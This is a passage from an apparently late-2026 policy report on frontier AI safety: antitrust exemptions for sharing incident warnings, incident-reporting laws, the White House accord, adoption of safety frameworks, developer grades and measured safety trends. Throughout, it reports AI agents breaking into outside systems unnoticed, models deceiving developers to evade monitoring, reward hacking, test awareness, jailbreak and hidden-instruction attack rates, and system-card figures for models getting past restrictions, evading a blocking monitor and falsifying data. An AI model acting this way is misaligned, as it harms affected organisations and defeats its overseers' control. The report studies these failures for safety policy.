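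Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier is among the legally riskier proposals. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow down can look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI is probably right that existing law lets companies warn each other about accidents, but Amodei has the better case if they also want to agree on when to stop.

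Capabilities of concern are one of the categories that Forum members have agreed to discuss, but Mondaq lists model capabilities among the subjects that may affect competition. A company can tell the others that its model has become dangerously good at biology without saying when it plans to sell it, but lawyers will want to attend such discussions.

Current and former antitrust enforcers are sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use it to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a specific concern.

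The Justice Department is also reportedly considering new guidance. It can already review a proposal from companies and tell them whether it plans to challenge the arrangement. Such assurances bind only the government's enforcers, so a customer, a smaller rival or a state could still sue, although a court might take the guidance into account. That risk is fairly small for a company that mainly wants to pass on a warning, so competition law seems to be a reason to share the warning carefully, not to withhold it.

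### The exemption in Congress

The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) proposes a limited exemption. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*. It would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, and loss of control over AI systems. Because it covers loss of control, it would more clearly allow companies to share information about accidents than the Forum's agreement does.

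The sponsors' announcement of the bill, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, puts distillation by foreign adversaries first and refers more generally to other risks from frontier AI. Google supports the bill. In a statement published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), it welcomed clear rules for sharing information about threats and working together on standards and benchmarks.

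According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, a company could use the exemption only as a defence after being sued, and would have to show that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the conduct, and price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. These limits should reassure critics who fear a cartel, but they would reassure companies less, since companies would still have to go to court to use the exemption.

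A House version proposed by Representative Bob Latta, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would allow more than an exchange of warnings. One clause covers sharing information and assistance, and another covers coordinating strategies that reduce security risks through delay. The second clause is much closer to the pacing that Amodei wants and enforcers distrust.

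The exemption isn't law. In September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff bill had been added to the annual defence bill (article carried by Claims Journal). Gold (2026) reported two days later, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The House has passed its version of the bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, and debate had still not started by early November.

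At the end of November, lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the final bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Negotiators could keep the exemption, rewrite it or drop it. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption by the end of the year, its supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Reports that the law requires

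Compulsory reporting removes the advantage of staying silent while rivals confess. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require it from frontier developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
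- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

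Three of the four categories require actual harm, so they leave out most of the events that other developers could learn from in time to prevent it. Nobody died or was injured in the July break-in, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category clearly covers a near miss. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived the company and whether the test was designed to provoke their behaviour.

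New York and the EU impose their own duties. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | What other developers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Anonymous, combined information once a year from 2027 |
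| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual report |
| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine access |

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category would fit an attack by an AI agent much better than anything in California's law. However, the reporting duty is easier to apply to a model already on the market than to one still in testing.

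None of these laws provides for sending reports to the developers that could use them. California lets the Office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and exempts the reports from public records requests. If a developer reported an incident in February 2027, shortly after the Office published its first annual summary, other developers would learn about it from the next summary eleven months later, which would combine it with other cases and omit the company's name. Most of them would have released several new models by then.

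Confidentiality has advantages. A company may tell a regulator things it would never publish, and a regulator that receives reports from every developer can notice what they have in common. For example, it might have noticed the testing contractor that three companies reportedly shared in 2026. For this to work, the law has to require companies to report such events, and the regulator needs staff who understand them and are allowed to issue warnings.

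The cybersecurity system comes closer to this. The House defence bill would require the federal government to remain able to share signs of cyberattacks in real time, so a report from one company can protect another within hours. An AI version could remove the company's name and trade secrets from each report and send the rest to every developer within days, with the full investigation to follow.

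### What the federal bills would change

Members of Congress have proposed several national reporting systems. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A company that reported an incident 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

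In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national duties, including incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. A single federal authority could compare cases more easily than several states. But if the national duties were weaker than the state laws, developers might report less.

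Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only less strict state laws and requires companies to report more kinds of incidents. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also covers Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would create a voluntary reporting system alongside tests of frontier models before release. A voluntary system can accept reports of near misses that no law defines, and companies might be more open if a report couldn't lead to a penalty. Like the Forum, it would depend on companies being willing to admit what went wrong.

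Two other federal schemes have similar names but serve different purposes. The House defence bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes as covering the Defense Department's own systems. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers. It could help a software company fix its product before an AI agent attacks it, but it isn't meant to explain to AI developers why an agent attacked.

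### The White House accord

While Congress argued, the Trump administration took a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, an internal team verifies that the monitoring works, an outside auditor examines it, and a committee of independent directors receives the results.

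Representatives of the companies met the administration's task force on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
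| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The controls on access to computer systems address the failure that four of the six signatories had in 2026. The accord therefore extends a lesson from those incidents to xAI and Nvidia, which had not announced similar break-ins. The minimum standards are due just over six months after OpenAI's first announcement, which is quick for a common standard. But the companies have promised only to have a standard, and each can decide how demanding its own will be.

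The companies have not settled what the controls will cover. They agreed to monitor "critical areas" without fully defining them, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but not a fine.

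Very little in the accord passes information between companies. The auditor reports to the company's own directors, and none of the commitments due in December requires a company to show rivals what its auditor found. The signatories also promised to meet regularly and develop common standards and best practices, which may later become law. If companies share their auditors' findings at those meetings, the meetings could be the part of the accord that most helps them learn from each other. An auditor shared by several signatories could also help.

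xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, though neither was a member of the Forum when it reached its sharing agreement in 2025. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both companies belong to the Forum. Chinese developers take part in neither the accord nor the Forum.

### A standards body run with the industry

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. A permanent body could respond to an accident at one company by setting requirements for all developers, which neither the Forum nor the accord does at present. For example, if an investigation found that agents had escaped through a software service, the body could require every developer to close that route and could check that they had.

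Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering a similar arrangement, an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers have to belong to FINRA and pay for it. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work. Because brokers can't simply leave, FINRA has a power over careless members that the Forum lacks.

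The main objection is that leading firms would write the rules for their rivals. They employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so they would supply much of the expertise. They could also honestly believe that their own expensive methods are the only safe ones. Suppose a rule costs $20 million a year to follow. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with $100 million. The smaller company might have to give up even if its models were no more dangerous than the larger company's.

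Ferguson expressed the same suspicion in his remark about moat-digging, and as a vice chair of the White House task force he has influence over what happens next. The suspicion doesn't show that a particular rule is unnecessary. A small company that trains a model able to attack power grids creates much the same danger as a large company that does so, and exempting it would leave out one of the developers that most needs safety lessons. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by basing a company's duties on what its systems can do.

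Who controls the body would matter more than whether the industry takes part. Engineers from the leading companies could explain what went wrong and which fixes work, while people with no stake in those companies decide what to require and publish their reasons. Smaller developers could then challenge expensive rules that did little for safety. The companies would also need to give the body their accident reports, including the ones they currently keep from each other. Otherwise, it would write rules with less information than the firms it supervises.

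## Developers that adopt safety practices late, never, or only for a time

Shared knowledge makes later attempts safer only if other developers adopt it in time and keep following it. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed after three months and Meta after 17, but DeepSeek still had none in June 2026.

### How long the followers took

Publishing a framework and publishing test results are separate practices, and a different company was first with each. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had outsiders test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and published their findings. Anthropic didn't publish comparable results until a year later, although it had a framework by then. Each adoption lag below starts from the date the first company adopted that practice.

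| Developer | First framework | Lag in months | First dangerous-capability results for a flagship model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 | March 2024, Claude 3 | 12 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | March 2023, GPT-4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | March 2024, Gemini 1.0 | 12 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | July 2024, Llama 3.1 | 16 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 or 23 | August 2025, Grok 4 | 29 |
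| Mistral | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | None for Mistral Large 3 | Over 38 |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | None for Qwen 3.5 Max | Over 38 |
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | None for V4 | Over 38 |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | None for GLM-5 | Over 38 |

The entries for the last four companies come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June. The institute examined only each company's current flagship model, so any of these four lags would be shorter if the company had published results for an earlier model. Z.ai reported how well GLM-5 finds flaws in real software, but as a measure of the model's ability rather than its risk.

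The 17-month lags probably had more to do with a deadline than with slow learning from Anthropic's example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published something that month, although Anthropic's framework had been available to them since 2023.

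Of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety framework, 12 had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral and Z.ai, two of the 20, still had no public framework almost 16 months after the deadline. People in China certainly knew how to write one by then. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier framework with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI in July 2025, 22 months after Anthropic published its own.

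### Whether the practice arrives before the capability

Followers catch up much faster in capability than in adopting safety frameworks. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months. Of the followers in the table, only OpenAI adopted a framework within seven months. Meta's adoption lag was 10 to 13 months longer than the capability lags. DeepSeek has no known framework and has already lagged longer than Meta did.

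The comparison makes the followers look worse than they were, because Anthropic published its framework long before it had a model that needed one. A follower is late only if it reaches the dangerous capability before it adopts the practice. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. A follower four to seven months behind would have reached the same level between September and December 2025. Meta and xAI had frameworks by then, so their long lags did no harm in this respect. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had no public framework in June 2026, five to eight months after such a follower would have needed one.

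This calculation is rough because the capability lags are for open models in general and for hacking, and a company could be further behind in biology. DeepSeek has published no biological tests of V4, so outsiders can't tell from its documents whether the model has reached that level. The calculation is also weak because a framework doesn't protect anyone until its developer acts on it.

The early start also won't help with the next practice. If a leader finds a fix only when its own model becomes dangerous, a follower has four to seven months to adopt it, and most followers in the table have never adopted a framework that quickly. They have been faster with some safeguards. OpenAI and xAI described filters for biological weapons two and three months after Anthropic deployed its own, within the shortest estimate of the capability lag.

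### Having a framework and following it

The five companies with frameworks also publish test results, but some are less thorough than others. The Future of Life Institute looked for results on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported results on all five risks. OpenAI and Meta left out manipulation, and xAI left out automated AI research.

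Meta's tests of its Muse Spark model show a framework working roughly as intended. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added protections, decided for itself that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model.

A company can also follow some safety practices without having a safety framework, so counting only frameworks would miss them. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba has a framework, but reviewers for the institute credited Z.ai with a meaningful system for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers.

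Even the leaders have let human uplift trials lapse. In these trials, some people attempt a task related to building a weapon with an AI model's help, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned one since GPT-5. An outside laboratory, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, ran a trial that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google reported none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the nine companies reported a trial for the flagship model that the institute assessed.

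Companies may have good reasons for not running new trials. Trials are slow, companies replace their models every few months, and a company that already assumes its model is dangerous has less to gain from proving it. Anthropic, for example, gave Opus 4.7 strong biological safeguards without a new trial. But these trials come closest to measuring whether a model helps a real person do harm, which is what people worry about. If companies stop running them, they have to infer the answer from written tests.

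### Three attempts to grade the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as red-teaming, sharing information and protecting model weights. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

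OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

Those zeros don't prove that the weights were unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, and some of the other companies largely don't develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend that future commitments fit each company's business and include a way to check compliance.

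The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The Forum may have helped them learn from each other, but companies that already cared about safety were also more likely to join it. The study does not cover xAI or any Chinese developer, because none of them had signed.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

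The study's most useful measure of how much developers could learn from each other is the "peer ceiling", which combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic. The potential gain was largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20% and the peer ceiling was 75%.

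Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by copying each other, but even the imaginary company that copied everything would miss almost half the marks. Some of the missing parts are hard technical problems, such as how to keep a system under control if it works against its developer. Others are easier, such as appointing a risk officer, which doesn't require a research breakthrough.

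The newest rating, the Future of Life Institute's, is the broadest. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that range from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. The institute's summary also gives the previous grades:

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
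| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one received a higher grade, three stayed the same and four received a lower one. The lower half of the table isn't catching up, as it should be if followers were learning quickly from the leaders. However, between the two editions the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use and brought in a new reviewer, which could explain some of the lower grades.

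The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could have sound reasons to decline both.

### What the grades miss

Anthropic came first and OpenAI second in an assessment that closed on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By then, Claude had already broken into other organisations' systems without Anthropic noticing. The reviewers couldn't have known this because they worked from documents and survey answers, which wouldn't show an open network connection or a log that nobody was reading.

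The leaders may still be safer than the rest, since a company that never searches its test logs has no break-ins to report. But a high grade mostly means that a company has told the public about sensible practices, and it is weak evidence that staff follow them when they are busy.

Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match what companies do, and that their scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Public documents can also leave out safety practices that a company has. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that the public can't see.

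The ratings aren't independent of each other, because the Future of Life Institute used the indicators and some of the evidence of SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues. Both ranked Anthropic first for its framework, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be. Nobody has shown that companies with better grades have a lower chance of failure per attempt, because there are no catastrophic failures to compare the grades with.

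### xAI's system cards

xAI promised a framework in Seoul, published a draft on time in February 2025, and said it would finish the framework within three months. It took six. In the meantime, on 9 July, it released Grok 4 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had adopted the testing before it adopted the publishing.

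xAI published a finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, 42 days after the model's release. It published the card for Grok 4.1 on the day that model came out in November, so it had caught up within four months, at least on timing.

The results in the card were less encouraging. xAI's framework requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as its belief. Grok 4's rate was 43%. Grok 4.1's was 46%, or 49% when it reasoned first, which shows that a developer can comply with a framework like this one while its models become less honest.

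METR counts xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks give conditions for stopping a release. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, and concluded that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding".

xAI's record got worse in 2026. Its overall grade fell to an F, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. xAI responded in January by blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Methods for preventing much of this were already fairly mature, so the problem was mainly one of adoption. For the first time since the index began, xAI also didn't answer the institute's survey.

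By the end of 2026, xAI had signed the White House accord, but Grok 4.7 still cheated in about half of Gray Swan's reward-hacking scenarios.

### DeepSeek's safeguards

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which the Center considered the most secure of them, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The Center also hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents read while they worked. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

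The Center is part of the Commerce Department, which used the results to promote American AI, so it would be good to have other tests as well. But the gap is too large to be explained by a slightly unfair set-up. A more important limitation is that the Center ran the downloaded model on its own computers, without the filters that DeepSeek uses on its service.

DeepSeek had made this distinction two weeks earlier, in an article on R1 in *Nature*. It described the safety of the model alone as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, and said its risk control system raised this to a high standard. It also acknowledged that sharing the weights creates a risk of misuse. The risk control system is a fair answer for DeepSeek's app, but it doesn't cover the copies that people download.

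The article was progress for DeepSeek, which had released R1 in January 2025 with very little information on safety. But when it released V4 in 2026, it reported nothing in any of the five areas of dangerous capability that the Future of Life Institute checked.

Later tests suggest that open weights matter at least as much as a developer's nationality. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found open models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Attackers using hidden instructions like those in the Center's test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, but 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia, an American company with a published framework. Open models from Z.ai, Nvidia and the Chinese company Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking.

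Chinese developers also have less reason to write voluntary policies for the public, because Chinese law already requires them to assess the security of their models before release and to register their algorithms. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The institute accounted for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation.

But those rules mostly concern content and data. The institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. A government safety framework recommends regular testing for loss of control. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication as dangers, but requires testing only for hacking. The reviewers described leaving the most extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity", and that choice would be easier to defend if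 the government had already said how to handle those risks.

### Pledges that companies withdrew

Anthropic promised in its 2023 framework that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Other companies copied the idea, and by December 2025 METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks.

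In February 2026, after 29 months, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped the promise. It now says it would consider a pause under conditions that depend partly on its competitors. It no longer expects to stop if it doesn't have a significant lead. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

This is close to Karnofsky's argument for a careful leader that stays ahead, and it isn't obviously wrong. Under the new framework, Anthropic now also publishes regular reports on risk and plans for improving safety, and has committed to outside reviews. The institute's reviewers still considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. But one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because rivals could now cite it.

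The institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their commitments to pause. With Anthropic, they are four of the eight companies on METR's list, including all the most advanced ones. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. A count of adopters from 2025 would now overstate how far the practice has spread.

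Several frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly what it is doing, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to its 2024 framework. It reasoned that if someone else was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it.

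The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a filter on Claude prevents very little. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's poorly controlled system doesn't make an escape by a developer's own system any less likely or less harmful. If the developer also goes without safeguards, it adds a second possible source of disaster.

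Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of failure with a safeguard and a 5% chance without it. If they all keep it, the chance of at least one failure is about 5%. If one drops it, that chance rises to about 9%. Each of the others can then truthfully say that dropping it too would add only three or four percentage points. If they all drop it, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 23%. Stelling and colleagues have the same worry about companies that measure their risk against their competitors', since standards could fall without anyone deciding to lower them.

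Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, goes further, saying on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Their behaviour later in the year was more mixed. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training without waiting for a rival to go first. A company can pause without having pledged to, and it can break a pledge, but without one the public can neither predict whether it will pause nor hold it to doing so.

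### Why some developers lag

Cost explains some gaps in safety practice better than others. A trial with human participants takes money and time, and even the richest companies have stopped reporting such trials for their newest models. Publishing existing test results takes little of either. If Hendrycks was right about Grok 4, xAI had run tests before July 2025 but left out the results. A safeguard that annoys customers or delays a release may cost far more than the research behind it, but that can't explain why a company has no safety framework at all.

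Lack of staff is a more plausible reason for a small company. The institute's reviewers raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades a little because both have dedicated safety teams, and they found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI. But xAI can afford to train models near the frontier. If it has too few safety researchers, that is probably because it prioritized other work or such researchers preferred to work elsewhere.

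Developers' doubts about the risk seem to matter a good deal to whether they adopt safety practices. Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI, and Mistral came last. Meta is a useful comparison because it ranked near the bottom even though it was already rich. The reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a change of leadership, and it now publishes much more thorough tests. It rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI fell, but its grade improved only from D to D+. Believing in the risk isn't enough, since Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and his company, xAI, got an F.

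Competition explains the reversals better than it explains the late starts. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it said openly that stopping alone made no sense while others continued. Its reason was not that it had stopped worrying or lacked money or people. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they would support a slowdown only if their main rivals joined under conditions everyone could verify, and none had agreed to go first.

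The last explanation is that the rankings exaggerate the differences between developers, because the leaders wrote the standards and then scored well on them. This has some merit, since frameworks emphasize protecting model weights and filtering requests, which suits companies that sell access to closed models. A developer that gives its weights away can't do either in the same way, however careful it is. If governments required these practices, the leaders would lose some of their cheapest competitors.

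But the leaders also do badly by outside standards. Anthropic scored 34% on criteria that Stelling and colleagues took from older industries. Many of the practices lagging companies lack would also suit an open model. DeepSeek could test whether V4 can help with biological weapons before releasing the weights, and it has more reason to do so than a closed developer because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

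## Whether newer models are safer, and whether the gains carry over to more dangerous ones

A company can earn a good grade for its documents while its models get no safer. To learn whether failures are becoming rarer, researchers have to run the same test on successive models. On most published tests of this kind, newer models do better than older ones. But one of the more serious failures became more common in 2026, and the tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. All of these tests measure failures far smaller than a catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about failure per attempt.

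### How long it takes to break a model's safeguards

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and time how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different requests it should refuse. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for dangerous biological information. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

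That is a big improvement, but it comes from only two systems. AISI doesn't name them, so they may come from different developers. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well once the testers had them, and AISI has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested. The better safeguards made jailbreaks take longer to find but didn't prevent them. Seven hours of expert work would put off many amateurs, but an expert only has to find a universal jailbreak once and can then share it until the developer fixes the weakness.

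Progress also varies a lot between companies. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Protection can vary even within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects.

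More capable models are not automatically harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, differences in score accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI attributes good safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them. Late adopters can therefore have good safeguards without having the best model, but a developer that makes no effort can't expect its next model to be safer.

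AISI credits the progress to several companies' work, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment, Anthropic's classifiers and faster fixing of known jailbreaks. So at least two leading developers improved at about the same time, by different methods.

Attackers are improving too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the number of hours an expert needs to find one is a weaker measure of how well protected a model is.

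### What OpenAI measured in its own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, contains the most detailed comparison of two successive models. OpenAI ran many of the same tests on Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It designed and graded most of them itself, but Apollo Research and Gray Swan ran the last two in this table. Lower numbers are better.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
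|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a second model that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
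| Falsified data in simulated research (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | 27.0% | 8.5% |

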